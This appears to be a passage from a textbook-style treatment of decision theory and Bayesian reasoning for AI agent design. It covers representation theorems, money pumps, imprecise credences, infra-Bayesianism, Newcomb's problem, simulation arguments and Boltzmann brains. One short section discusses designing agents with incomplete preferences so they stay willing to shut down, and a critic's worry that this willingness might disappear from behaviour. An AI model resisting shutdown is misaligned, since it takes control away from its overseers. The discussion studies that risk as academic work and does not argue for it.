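They can then vary the prior and see whether the agent would act differently, which statisticians call a sensitivity analysis. After one alarm, the leak agent should close the valve on any prior above about 0.006, so designers don't need to agree on whether the prior is 0.02 or 0.05 before installing the agent. The check is less reassuring for the hypothesis that the alarm's rates will swap tomorrow, because today's readings don't change the credence the designer assigned to it.

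## Choosing a rule for action

Once an agent has credences, it needs a rule for using them to choose acts. The leak agent maximized expected utility, but a designer could have given it another rule, such as choosing the act whose worst outcome is least bad. The usual argument for expected utility starts from conditions on preferences that each look reasonable, then proves that any agent meeting all of them chooses as an expected-utility maximizer would.

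### The axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem of this kind in the 1940s. Their agent chooses between lotteries, which give outcomes with known probabilities. They assume four axioms:

- *Completeness:* for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity:* if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
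- *Independence:* if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when both lotteries otherwise give the same thing.
- *Continuity:* if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z.

Continuity is perhaps the least familiar axiom. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) gives the example of someone who violates it by preferring two candy bars to one but refusing to accept any risk of sudden death, however small, to get the second.

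According to the theorem, an agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when we can give each outcome a utility such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. These utilities are unique once we choose a zero and a unit. If no damage has a utility of 0 and a flood has −100, the leak agent's utility of −10 for closing the valve means that it is indifferent between closing the valve and a lottery with a 10% chance of a flood and a 90% chance of no damage.

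The leak agent doesn't know the objective probability of a leak, though. Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 covers agents in this position. Its options are acts, which lead to an outcome in each possible state of the world. In words, Savage assumes that:

- the agent's preferences among acts are complete and transitive;
- if two acts have the same outcome in some states, the preference between them doesn't depend on what that shared outcome is (the *sure-thing principle*);
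- the agent ranks outcomes in the same order whatever the state;
- which of two events the agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize;
- the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes;
- the agent can divide the states so finely that changing an act's outcome in any one part never reverses a strict preference.

Savage derives both a single probability function and a utility function from his axioms, though he needs one more axiom if there are infinitely many outcomes. *On rereading Savage* (2021) compares this with the earlier results. De Finetti took the value of money for granted and derived probabilities, while von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities for granted and derived utilities.

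### Do the theorems reveal what an agent believes?

The representation theorems show that an agent chooses *as if* it were maximizing expected utility, but not that it actually has the credences they attribute to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* credits this point to Lyle Zynda and to Meacham and Weisberg's *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011).

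After one alarm, for example, the leak agent has a credence of 0.279 in a leak. We could instead describe it as having a credence of 0.5, and multiply its utilities by 0.558 in states with a leak and by 1.442 in states without one. Leaving the valve open then has an expected utility of 0.5 × (−55.8), or −27.9, and closing it has an expected utility of 0.5 × (−5.58) + 0.5 × (−14.42), or −10. Both values are the same as before. The two descriptions imply the same preferences in every choice the agent could face, even though they give it different credences in a leak.

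Savage gets a unique probability function by considering only utilities that don't vary with the state, but his axioms don't guarantee that the agent's utilities are like that. One can reply that a description with such utilities best explains the agent's behavior, which is often plausible. A designer can read the credences of a program that stores them explicitly, but needs evidence beyond Savage's theorem to identify the credences of a system that acquired its behavior through training.

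### Allais and Ellsberg

Many people's choices don't fit the axioms at all. Maurice Allais gave a famous example in the 1950s. A lottery has 100 tickets, and the prizes, in dollars, are:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| B | 0 | 5 million | 1 million |
| C | 1 million | 1 million | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 million | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A is certain to make them rich, but prefer D to C, because both will probably pay nothing and D has the larger prize. No utilities fit both choices. If u is the utility of a prize, preferring A to B requires that

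0.11 × u(1 million) > 0.10 × u(5 million) + 0.01 × u(0)

and preferring D to C requires the opposite. The pattern violates independence. A and B give the same prize for tickets 12 to 100, as do C and D, so that column shouldn't affect either preference. Without it, the choice between A and B is the same as the choice between C and D.

Daniel Ellsberg's example of 1961 concerns unknown probabilities. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The agent will draw one ball, and the bets pay, in dollars:

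| Bet on | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In each case they choose the bet whose chance of winning they know. But an expected-utility maximizer would have the first preference only if its credence in black were below 1/3, and the second only if it were above 1/3. These preferences violate Savage's sure-thing principle, because they reverse when the payoff for yellow, which is the same for both bets, changes.

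### Weighing risks differently

Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that people with Allais's preferences may be rational. On her theory, an agent has credences, utilities and an attitude to risk, which is represented by a function r. To evaluate a gamble, the agent starts with the utility of its worst outcome. It then adds each successive increase in utility, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is the gamble's expected utility. If r(p) = p², unlikely improvements count for less.

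Suppose that r(p) = p² and that prizes of 0, 1 million and 5 million dollars have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. The four lotteries then have these values:

- A: 1
- B: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- C: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- D: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

So the agent prefers A to B and D to C, as many people do. But the theory doesn't help with Ellsberg's urn, because an agent with a single credence in black prefers whichever 100-dollar bet it thinks more likely to win, whatever its attitude to risk.

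The main reply to Buchak concerns sequences of choices. Suppose her agent holds lottery A. If the winning ticket is one of the first 11, someone will offer, before revealing which, to swap the agent's million for the prize under B. At that point, the swap gives a 10/11 chance of 5 million dollars, which the agent values at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65. It values a sure million at 1, so it will accept. But an agent that will accept the swap effectively holds B now, and it values B less than A. It would therefore pay a small fee today to prevent the offer, although it could keep its million for free by refusing the swap.

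Gustafsson uses sequences like this against both Allais's and Ellsberg's preferences. One reply is that the agent should be *resolute*, meaning that it should plan to refuse the swap and then stick to the plan. Gustafsson objects that the agent will prefer to accept the swap when it is offered, and that choosing against its own preference would be irrational. He adds that a plan that removed the option of accepting would change the decision problem. These objections have some force against the claim that the agent's preferences are rational, but they matter less to a designer, who can write the commitment into the program before any offers arrive, so that it keeps the million and pays no fee.

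### Money pumps and advanced AI

The simplest argument from sequences of choices is against cyclic preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* gives the example of an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces, and quinces to apples. If the agent has an apple, we can offer it a quince for the apple, then a pear for the quince, and then the apple back for the pear plus a cent. In this scheme, called a *money pump*, the agent prefers what it gets in each trade but ends up with its original apple and one cent less.

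An agent that sees all three offers coming can avoid this one. It knows that if it takes the pear, it will go on to buy back the apple, and it prefers the quince to an apple that costs a cent, so it stops at the quince. But Gustafsson describes a scheme that works even against an agent with foresight. The agent starts with an apple, and accepting any offer ends the sequence:

1. Pay a cent and keep the apple.
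2. Swap the apple for a pear.
3. Swap the apple for a quince.

The agent would accept the last offer because it prefers quinces to apples, so at step 2 it is effectively choosing between a pear and a quince, and would take the pear. At step 1 it is therefore choosing between the apple minus a cent and a pear, so it pays the cent. It could have kept the apple for free by refusing every offer.

Many writers on AI safety have concluded that sufficiently capable AI systems will avoid such losses and must therefore maximize expected utility. They often appeal to "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility may choose a strategy that is worse for it than another available one in some respect and better in none. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) argues that no such theorem exists. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and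 of Savage don't mention losses. Dutch book arguments do, but they constrain only credences. The complete class theorem, which people also cite, assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

Money-pump arguments might fill the gap, but completeness is a problem for them. In Thornley's example, an agent chooses between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. It might prefer neither, and still prefer neither if we added a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this attitude a *preferential gap*. If the agent were indifferent, it would prefer the egg with the extra dollar.

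One might object that the agent has to choose something, so it must have some preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, completeness may come automatically if a preference is just a disposition to choose, but not if it is a judgment that one option is better. Thornley replies that even dispositions can reveal a gap in the agent's preferences, because we can check whether small improvements to an option change what the agent chooses.

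An agent with a gap might swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, since it has no preference against either trade. But nothing forces it to do so. Gustafsson therefore constructs a scheme meant to force the loss. The agent starts with the egg, and accepting an offer again ends the sequence:

1. Pay 1 dollar and keep the egg.
2. Pay 2 dollars and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
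4. Swap the egg for the album and pay 1 dollar.

At step 4 the agent might do either. So if it refuses the album at step 3, it could end up with the album minus a dollar, which is worse, and couldn't end up with anything it prefers to the album. A cautious agent therefore accepts at step 3. At step 2 it might pay 2 dollars or go on to get the album. By the same reasoning, refusing at step 1 risks a loss of 2 dollars and can't lead to anything it prefers, so it pays 1 dollar.

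Thornley responds with a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one the agent previously turned down. If the agent has refused to pay 1 dollar, it won't pay 2, and if it has refused the album, it won't take the album minus a dollar. It ends up with the egg or the album without paying anything. If the agent has foresight and its strict preferences are transitive, the policy also never makes it choose against a preference.

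Gustafsson rejects policies of this kind because he thinks options that are no longer available shouldn't affect a choice. That principle is reasonable for someone deciding whether to finish a bad meal, but it is less clear why a capable machine would follow it when ignoring it has no downside and prevents losses. So Thornley seems right that money pumps don't show that advanced AI systems will have complete preferences. This also weakens the case for the other three axioms, because Gustafsson's arguments for them assume completeness, though his argument against cyclic preferences does not.

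Bales (2025), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, disputes the prediction on other grounds. No one has constructed a proper money pump for agents that violate continuity. The closest argument shows that such an agent would pay a fixed price to avoid an arbitrarily small risk, which is odd but isn't a guaranteed loss. Bales also doubts that AI systems will avoid every possible money pump, because immunity helps only against exploiters the system meets and takes computation it could use for something else. Companies survive even though majority voting can give their boards cyclic preferences.

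Finally, Bales points out that we can't predict anything about what a system will do just from knowing that it maximizes *some* utility function. We also need to know something about what it values. If an agent pays three cents to trade its way back to an apple, for example, we can still describe it as maximizing utility by saying that it values a pear at noon and an apple at one o'clock. Bales still thinks that pressure to avoid exploitation may make AI systems more like expected-utility maximizers than they would otherwise be, which is more plausible than the original claim.

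Some designers want agents that violate the axioms. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes a choice rule that lets an agent with preferential gaps avoid foreseeable losses, in the hope that the agent can be capable and still willing to shut down. A critic in the discussion of the paper objects that such an agent would pick a plan at the start and then act as though its preferences were complete. If so, the gap might disappear from its behavior when the designer needs it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also gives up continuity, by giving an instruction to shut down absolute priority over the agent's other tasks.

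### Imprecise credences

Ellsberg's urn suggests a different change. Perhaps an agent that knows only that between 0 and 60 of the 90 balls are black shouldn't have a single credence in black. It could have *imprecise credences*, represented by a set of probability functions. Together, these functions would give black every probability from 0 to 2/3.

The main argument for imprecise credences is that a single number doesn't show how much evidence supports it. An agent may have a credence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads because it has seen 10,000 tosses, or because it knows nothing about the coin. Defenders of imprecise credences think weak evidence doesn't justify so exact an opinion. Their opponents can reply that a precise agent does treat the two cases differently, because a few more tosses will change its credence much more in the second. This is true, but it doesn't explain why the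 credence should start at exactly 0.5.

Imprecise credences have two awkward features. One is *dilation*, in which new evidence makes a precise credence imprecise. Suppose the leak agent has a credence of 0.5 that a fair coin has landed heads, and credences from 0.1 to 0.9 that a spare pump works. A technician then reports that the coin landed heads if and only if the pump works. The agent's credences in heads now also range from 0.1 to 0.9. They would have spread in the same way if the technician had reported that the coin landed heads if and only if the pump is broken. The agent therefore knows in advance that either report will make it less definite about the coin. Defenders can reply that the report ties the coin to a question about which the agent knows little, but it is still strange that the agent could predict the change.

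The other problem is that some sets of credences never narrow. Each alarm multiplies the odds of a leak by 19, but if the leak agent's priors include every number between 0 and 1, its posteriors still do after a thousand alarms. If the priors run only from 0.01 to 0.05, the posteriors run from 0.16 to 0.5 after one alarm and from 0.785 to 0.95 after two. So the designer has to choose the limits of the set, which is easier than choosing one prior but raises the same questions.

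### Deciding with a set of probabilities

An agent with imprecise credences has a range of expected utilities for each act, so it needs a new decision rule. Suppose the leak agent's credences in a leak run from 0.05 to 0.2. It can also close the valve halfway, which costs less than closing it fully but prevents only some of the damage:

| Act | Utility if no leak | Utility if leak | Expected utility at 0.05 | Expected utility at 0.2 |
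|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave open | 0 | −100 | −5 | −20 |
| Close halfway | −5 | −65 | −8 | −17 |
| Close fully | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Three well-known rules give different answers:

- *Maximality* permits an act unless some other act has a higher expected utility on every probability function in the set. It permits all three acts. Closing halfway is better than closing fully at 0.05, and better than leaving the valve open at 0.2, so neither alternative beats it throughout.
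- *E-admissibility*, which the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed, permits an act only if it is best on at least one probability function in the set. Leaving the valve open is best below 0.1 and closing it fully is best above 0.1. Closing halfway is never best, so the rule excludes it.
- *Worst-case expected utility* requires the act whose lowest expected utility is highest. The lowest values are −20, −17 and −10, so the agent must close the valve fully.

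E-admissibility seems better than maximality here, since it is hard to see why the agent should close the valve halfway when doing so doesn't maximize expected utility under any probability function it takes seriously. But either rule may permit several acts, so the designer must add a way to pick one.

The worst-case rule selects an action in this example, and it also fits Ellsberg's preferences. The worst-case chance of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, and 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow". But the rule ignores everything except the worst case. If the agent could only leave the valve open or close it fully, and closing it had a value of −19, the rule would still require closing it, because the worst case for leaving it open is −20. Yet at a credence of 0.05, leaving it open would be better by 14.

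Dilation can also lead an agent that follows the worst-case rule to pay to avoid information. Suppose the agent holds a bet that pays 100 if the coin landed heads, and someone will offer to buy the bet for 40 after the technician's report. Before the report, the bet is worth 50 to the agent. Afterwards its worst-case value is 10, whatever the report says, so the agent sells. The agent would therefore pay beforehand not to hear the report, since it would then keep a bet it values at 50 instead of selling it for 40.

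### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy developed *infra-Bayesianism* with Alexander Appel as an approach to learning when no hypothesis is true. It builds on the worst-case rule. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the term *realizability* for the assumption that the prior includes the true environment, and argues that this assumption is unsuitable for an agent that is part of the world it has to learn about. That world contains the agent and perhaps others at least as complex, so the agent can't represent all of it.

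An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave part of the environment unspecified, as in the earlier example of the even and odd bits. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility in the worst case that the hypothesis allows. If the true environment is among those the hypothesis allows, the agent can expect to do at least that well. Averaging over the allowed environments would lose this guarantee. As Kosoy told Filan in an interview, a Bayesian that wrongly treats the unpredictable part of its data as random may fail to learn even the predictable part.

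Its update rule also handles the coin bet. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent still counts what its policy would have earned in them, adding that amount to each probability function's score (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*).

In the bet example, let w be the probability that the pump works. The technician reports that the coin and pump match (heads and working, or tails and broken), which had a probability of 1/2. If the agent would have kept its bet after the opposite report, that case contributes 50 × (1 − w) to the expected payoff. Keeping the bet now contributes 50 × w, for a total of 50 whatever w is. Selling it for 40 contributes 20 instead, for a total of 20 + 50 × (1 − w), which is only 25 if w is 0.9. So the agent keeps the bet, as it would have planned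 to do beforehand, and has no reason to avoid the report. Kosoy told Filan that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already considered an equivalent rule in different mathematical terms. She said that part of her and Appel's contribution was to combine it with the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards.

Such agents may be too slow to use. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) studies a repeated game in which the agent knows the possible hypotheses but not which one is true. In each round, the agent picks an option and an adversary picks any probability distribution over outcomes that the true hypothesis allows. The agent's *regret* is how far its total reward falls short of what the best option guarantees under the true hypothesis.

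When the rewards and constraints are linear, Kosoy and Pathak give an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and whose regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. A game 100 times as long has about 10 times the regret, so the average regret per round approaches zero as the game gets longer. But they show that several small generalizations of the problem are NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for those is very unlikely.

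Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. In an uncertain environment, it had lower worst-case regret than standard learning agents. This is an encouraging sign that the theory can run on a computer, but an agent designed for the worst case is likely to do well by that measure.

### Newcomb's problem

Kosoy also wants infra-Bayesian agents to cope with environments that contain predictors of their behavior. The standard example is *Newcomb's problem*. A transparent box contains 1,000 dollars, and an opaque box contains either a million dollars or nothing. The agent can take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. Before the agent chooses, a very reliable predictor puts the million in the opaque box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and leaves the box empty otherwise.

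Suppose the agent believes the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. *Evidential decision theory* evaluates each act using the agent's credences given that the agent performs it. Taking only the opaque box then has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both boxes has an expected value of $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000, so under this theory the agent should take only the opaque box.

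In *causal decision theory*, an act's value depends only on what the act can cause. The agent's choice can't change what's already in the opaque box. If q is the agent's credence that the million is there, taking only the opaque box is worth q × 1,000,000 dollars, and taking both is worth 1,000 dollars more. This holds for every value of q, so the agent should take both.

Causal and evidential decision theory can recommend different acts even when the agent's credences and utilities are the same. In Newcomb's problem, defenders of causal decision theory say that taking only one box just gives up 1,000 dollars, while defenders of evidential decision theory point out that agents who do so usually end up much richer. The infra-Bayesian agent that Aryal and colleagues built takes one box, because it evaluates whole policies and its hypotheses allow the contents of the opaque box to depend on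 the policy. An agent whose source code others can read may face real versions of this problem, and its designer can't settle what it should do by giving it better credences.

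## What updating does to the hypothesis that all the evidence is false

All the rules for action above need credences, including the agent's credence that there is no building at all. The reply to Corabi was that an agent can give such a hypothesis some probability and still choose. Its probability after the agent has gathered evidence depends on exactly what the hypothesis predicts.

### Three ways to fake twenty readings

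Suppose the leak agent also has a flow meter that reports once an hour whether water is running. The agent predicts each report from what it knows of the tenants' habits. On the ordinary hypothesis that there is a building, each prediction has a 0.9 chance of being right, independently of the others. All 20 predictions over the next 20 hours are right. The ordinary hypothesis gives these readings a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12.

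Now consider three skeptical hypotheses on which there is no building and the readings come from a test rig:

- A *random rig* decides each reading by the equivalent of a fair coin toss.
- A *scripted rig* plays back a fixed list, which consists of exactly these 20 readings.
- A *perfect duplicate* simulates the building so well that every series of readings is as probable as it would be in a real one.

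As with the alarms, the ratio of the likelihoods gives the change in the odds:

| Hypothesis | Probability of the 20 readings | Effect on its odds against the ordinary hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary building | 0.12 | |
| Random rig | 0.00000095 | Divides them by about 127,000 |
| Scripted rig | 1 | Multiplies them by about 8 |
| Perfect duplicate | 0.12 | None |

Evidence can count against a skeptical hypothesis even if every possible observation is compatible with it. The random rig, for example, is compatible with any readings, but it makes the actual readings very improbable. An agent that started by thinking the random rig 1,000 times as likely as the building would now think the building about 127 times as likely as the rig. Even if two of the 20 predictions had failed, the readings would have favored the building by about 1,600 to 1.

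A skeptic gains little by tailoring the hypothesis to the evidence, even though the scripted rig fits the readings about 8 times better than the building does. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible scripts, and before the readings came in the agent had no reason to expect this one. If the agent gave scripted rigs a total credence of 0.01 and spread that evenly, this script started with a credence of about one in a hundred million, so a factor of 8 hardly matters. The readings favor the building over the scripted rigs as a group by 127,000 to 1, the same ratio as for the random rig, because picking a script at random amounts to tossing a coin for each reading.

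This result assumes that credence is spread evenly over the scripts, but someone who wanted to fool the agent would choose a convincing one. If rigs use only the 211 scripts on which at most two of the agent's predictions fail, the evidence favors the building by only 26 to 1. The more closely a rig's choice of script follows the probabilities of an ordinary building, the less the evidence counts against it, and a rig that matches them exactly is a perfect duplicate.

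No evidence changes the odds between the duplicate and the building. If they start at 1 to 1,000, they will still be 1 to 1,000 after a billion readings. The agent's credence in the duplicate can still rise, because its credence in other hypotheses falls. If the agent starts with credences of 0.5 in the building, 0.4 in the random rig and 0.1 in the duplicate, it ends with about 0.83 in the building and 0.17 in the duplicate. The prior alone also determines the odds between the ordinary hypothesis and any other that agrees with it about everything so far, such as the hypothesis that the alarm's error rates will swap tomorrow.

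### Reasons for a low prior

One reason to give the duplicate a low prior is that it is more complex than the ordinary hypothesis. It includes everything the ordinary hypothesis needs to predict the readings, plus a computer to run the simulation. If each extra bit of description halves the prior, even a short description of the computer makes the duplicate much less likely from the start.

The universal prior doesn't give a real pipe more weight than a rig that simulates one. It weights a program only by its length, and the agent checks only whether the program's output matches the meter's readings. A program that calculates the flow in a pipe and prints those readings could describe either the pipe or the rig. A designer who wants the agent to favor the pipe needs a prior over descriptions of the world, not only over series of readings. The ordinary hypothesis also may not be simpler in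 every sense, since a world that contains only a rig has far fewer things in it than a world with a city.

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel argued in 1990 that the ordinary hypothesis gives a better explanation than the skeptical one. In the ordinary world, two pipes can't be in the same place at the same time, and we need no special law to explain why. In a simulation, each pipe might correspond to a file with an entry for its location, and two files can have the same entry. The skeptical hypothesis is more complicated if it adds a rule against this, and explains less if it doesn't.

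Vogel's point seems to hold however the computer stores its data. If the computer instead stored a map with one entry for each place, two pipes could never share a place, but the skeptic would then need a rule to stop one pipe from appearing in two places. It is less clear why a hypothesis that explains more neatly should be more probable, and a designer who accepts Vogel's argument still has to decide how much more probable to make it.

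Both arguments depend on the premise that the agent needs a reason to consider the duplicate unlikely before it can trust its readings. James Pryor denied this in 2000. On his view, when it looks to someone as if there is a hand in front of them, the experience by itself justifies the belief that there is a hand. Other evidence can defeat the justification, but the person doesn't first need a reason to think the skeptic is wrong.

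Roger White objected in 2006 that this doesn't fit with Bayesian updating. Suppose the meter reports that water is running, and let S be the hypothesis that no water is running and a rig is faking that report. Before the report, the agent has a credence of 0.3 that water is running, 0.1 in S, and 0.6 that no water is running and nothing is faking a report. The meter reports running water 90% of the time when water is running, and otherwise only when a rig fakes the report. The probability of the report is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.37, so the credence in running water rises to 0.73. But the credence in S also rises, from 0.1 to 0.27.

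This happens whatever the numbers are, because S guarantees the report. Since S is false if water is running, the agent's credence in running water after the report can't exceed its earlier credence that S is false, which was 0.9. An agent that is nearly certain afterward that water is running must already have been nearly certain that nothing would fake the report, so the report can't have made it reject S.

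Pryor's defenders can reply that the earlier confidence needn't rest on any reason, or that someone without evidence shouldn't have precise credences at all. The first reply is consistent with White's argument, but the designer still has to write a low prior for S into the agent. The problem with the second is that if the agent's credences in S range over everything from 0 to 1, the report won't narrow them.

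### Counting copies and simulations

Other arguments try to show that the prior should be high. Suppose a designer runs ten copies of the leak agent, one in a building and nine on rigs, and sends all ten the same readings. An agent told this knows everything about the setup except which copy it is. Its credence about which copy it is would be *self-locating*, because it concerns who, where or when the agent is in a world it may otherwise know completely. Under the philosopher Adam Elga's principle of indifference, an agent should divide such credences evenly among copies with the same evidence. The agent should then have a credence of 0.9 that it is on a rig, which seems right.

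Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument applies similar reasoning to us. Suppose a fraction *f* of civilizations eventually run detailed simulations of their ancestors, and each of these civilizations runs *N* simulations. There are then *f* × *N* simulated histories for every real one. If *f* is 0.01 and *N* is 10,000, about 99% of people with experiences like ours live in simulations. Bostrom concludes only that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilizations become able to run such simulations, almost none of those that become able choose to run many, or we are almost certainly in a simulation.

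The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that the simulated people probably won't have the same evidence as we do. If our descendants simulate only squid-people, a human being can tell that she isn't one of them. If the simulations get the books on her shelf wrong, she can rule them out by looking. So the principle that settled the case of the ten agents doesn't apply.

Carlsmith thinks a better version of the argument compares whole worlds. Suppose a world has one real twenty-first century and nine simulated ones, and exactly one of the ten contains her shelf with exactly her books. Before she has seen anything, she has no reason to expect the shelf in the real history rather than in any particular simulation, so the ten possible versions of this world have the same prior. Seeing the books doesn't favor any version, since all ten versions contain them. Her credence that she is in the real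 history therefore can't be more than a ninth of her credence that she is in a simulation. If she gives 0.05 to the version with her shelf in the real history, she must give the other nine a total of 0.45.

This version avoids the problem of the books, but it relies on judging which worlds are similar enough to deserve equal priors. As with the cube factory, the answer can depend on how we describe the worlds, and Carlsmith is wary of the argument for this reason. The evidence that anyone can run so many simulations is also questionable, because it comes from computers in our world. If our world is a simulation, computers outside it may be quite different. The ten leak agents don't have this problem if they have independent evidence about the designer's setup, but for us the argument is mainly a claim about priors.

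### Boltzmann brains

Counting also leads to a skeptical hypothesis in physics. A *Boltzmann brain* is an observer that forms by chance from random motions of matter, with false memories of an orderly past, and usually falls apart soon afterwards. Boltzmann brains form extremely rarely, but in some cosmological models the universe lasts so long that they far outnumber ordinary observers. If we accept such a model, it seems we are probably Boltzmann brains.

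The usual response to a model that predicts mostly Boltzmann brains is to count that prediction against it. This approach takes the probability of our evidence, given a model, to be the share of the model's observers who have evidence like ours. If nearly all observers are Boltzmann brains with chaotic experiences, our orderly experience is extremely improbable, so the model loses probability to rivals that make such experience more likely. Page (2017, *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*) thinks conventional Bayesian reasoning is enough to reject these models, provided we can calculate how probable each theory makes our observations.

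The physicist Sean Carroll disagrees. In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017), he uses an example from James Hartle and Mark Srednicki to show what is wrong with treating ourselves as randomly chosen from all observers. Suppose we had good grounds for a credence of 0.5 that a trillion intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere. If they exist, over 99% of intelligent beings in the solar system are Jovians. If we treated ourselves as randomly chosen, being human would reduce our credence in the Jovians to less than 1%, although nobody had looked at Jupiter.

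To avoid this, Carroll considers a proposal by Radford Neal. An observer first takes into account everything it currently seems to perceive and remember, then divides its credence evenly among the observers who share all of that. We can then no longer infer anything about Jovians from being human. But in a universe with enough random fluctuations, nearly all the observers with exactly our evidence are fluctuations, so the Boltzmann brain hypothesis resembles the perfect duplicate. Looking through a telescope again to check that the sky is still there doesn't help, because most of the observers who remember seeing it twice are also fluctuations.

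Carroll replies that belief in such a model is *cognitively unstable*. Someone who concludes that they are a random fluctuation must also conclude that their knowledge of physics got into their head by chance. They then have no reason to trust the physics that led them to the conclusion. Carroll grants that the model might still be true, and that no evidence could count much against it. He recommends giving it a prior of zero, or very close to zero.

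This reply seems right as an objection to *believing* that one is a Boltzmann brain, because nobody could have a good argument for that belief. It is a weaker reason to think the hypothesis false, since some truths may be impossible to believe with good reason. A prior of exactly zero would also violate regularity, so a very small one is better. The reply works only against hypotheses that make the agent's memory or reasoning unreliable. An agent on a rig that simulates a building perfectly may have accurate records of its readings and reason flawlessly about them, so it can consider that hypothesis without undermining its own reasoning.

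*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that the problem isn't specific to any model of the universe. Even if no Boltzmann brains exist, a reasoner without an inductive bias must conclude that it is probably one, so the number of Boltzmann brains in a model is no reason to reject it. For example, the leak agent with an infinite λ expects chaos because of its prior, without needing a theory of cosmology. It considers every continuation equally likely, so even after 20 readings that matched its predictions, it gives a credence of only 0.0002 to at most two failures in the next 20. On the ordinary hypothesis, the probability is 0.68.

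### Induction instead of counting

Perhaps, then, the agent shouldn't count observers at all. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (Leuenberger, 2017) builds on Marcus Hutter's proposal that we should prefer the shortest complete theory, where a complete theory contains both the laws of the universe and instructions for finding the observer's experience within it. If each extra bit of instructions halves an observer's weight, a brain in a remote, unremarkable place gets very little, because finding it takes long instructions. The weights of all the instructions sum to at most 1, so adding more Boltzmann brains can't increase their total weight without limit. Together, they could still outweigh an ordinary observer whose own instructions were long.

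The physicist Markus Müller goes further and drops the question of which observer one is. Müller (2025), in *Algorithmic idealism*, asks what an agent should expect to observe next. He notes that physics can at most estimate how many Boltzmann brains there are, and that the step from this number to a credence needs an extra principle such as Elga's. Müller rejects that step and proposes two postulates instead:

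1. An agent at any moment is a pattern of information, its *self state*, which includes all its memories and experiences.
2. The chance that one self state follows another is whatever a universal method of induction would predict from the first.

An ordinary brain and a Boltzmann brain can both contain the same self state, and on this view the agent isn't one brain rather than the other. In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) compare the mistake of asking which brain the agent is to asking whether the number five is the number of fingers on someone's left hand or on their right.

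Müller has worked out a preliminary version in which a self state is a string of bits and a form of the universal prior gives the chance of each possible next bit. After *n* 1s in a row, for example, the chance of a 0 is about 1/*n* for most values of *n*. Regular patterns therefore tend to continue, so an agent with a long and orderly past should expect an orderly future, however many Boltzmann brains there are. It should also expect the moon to stay where it is, rather than turn into the face of a creature who announces that everything is a simulation.

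The approach has serious problems. In the preliminary version an agent can never forget anything, which Müller calls unrealistic. Kelvin McQueen, a critic of the theory who co-wrote the 2026 paper with Müller, asks what the chances are chances *of*. If there are selves that jump from one state to the next, a friend's self might jump somewhere improbable and leave behind a body with nobody in it. If a self is only a series of connected states, something has to connect them, but on Müller's view the states aren't in space or time. McQueen also questions whether a Boltzmann brain would experience ordinary life followed by sudden disintegration, as Müller's argument requires.

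A designer could use Müller's rule for prediction without accepting his account of reality. But the rule is then just the universal prior, which no computer can calculate, and the designer loses Müller's guarantee that the agent's experience will follow it. The approach also doesn't help with the perfect duplicate, because Müller holds that there is no real difference between living in basic reality and living in a perfectly accurate simulation of it. That may be acceptable for an agent that only has to predict its meter, but the leak agent is supposed to keep water out of an actual building.

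### Doubt about one's own reasoning

So far the agent has applied Bayes' theorem correctly, but it may also have evidence that it made a mistake. Philosophers call this *higher-order evidence*. Schoenfield's *Deferring to Doubt* adapts an example from Sophie Horowitz, in which a detective has two suspects in a jewel theft and starts with a credence of 0.5 that each is guilty. Working late at night, she reasons correctly from the evidence and concludes that Lucy stole the jewels. Her partner then tells her, truthfully, that her conclusions at that hour have been right no more often than chance.

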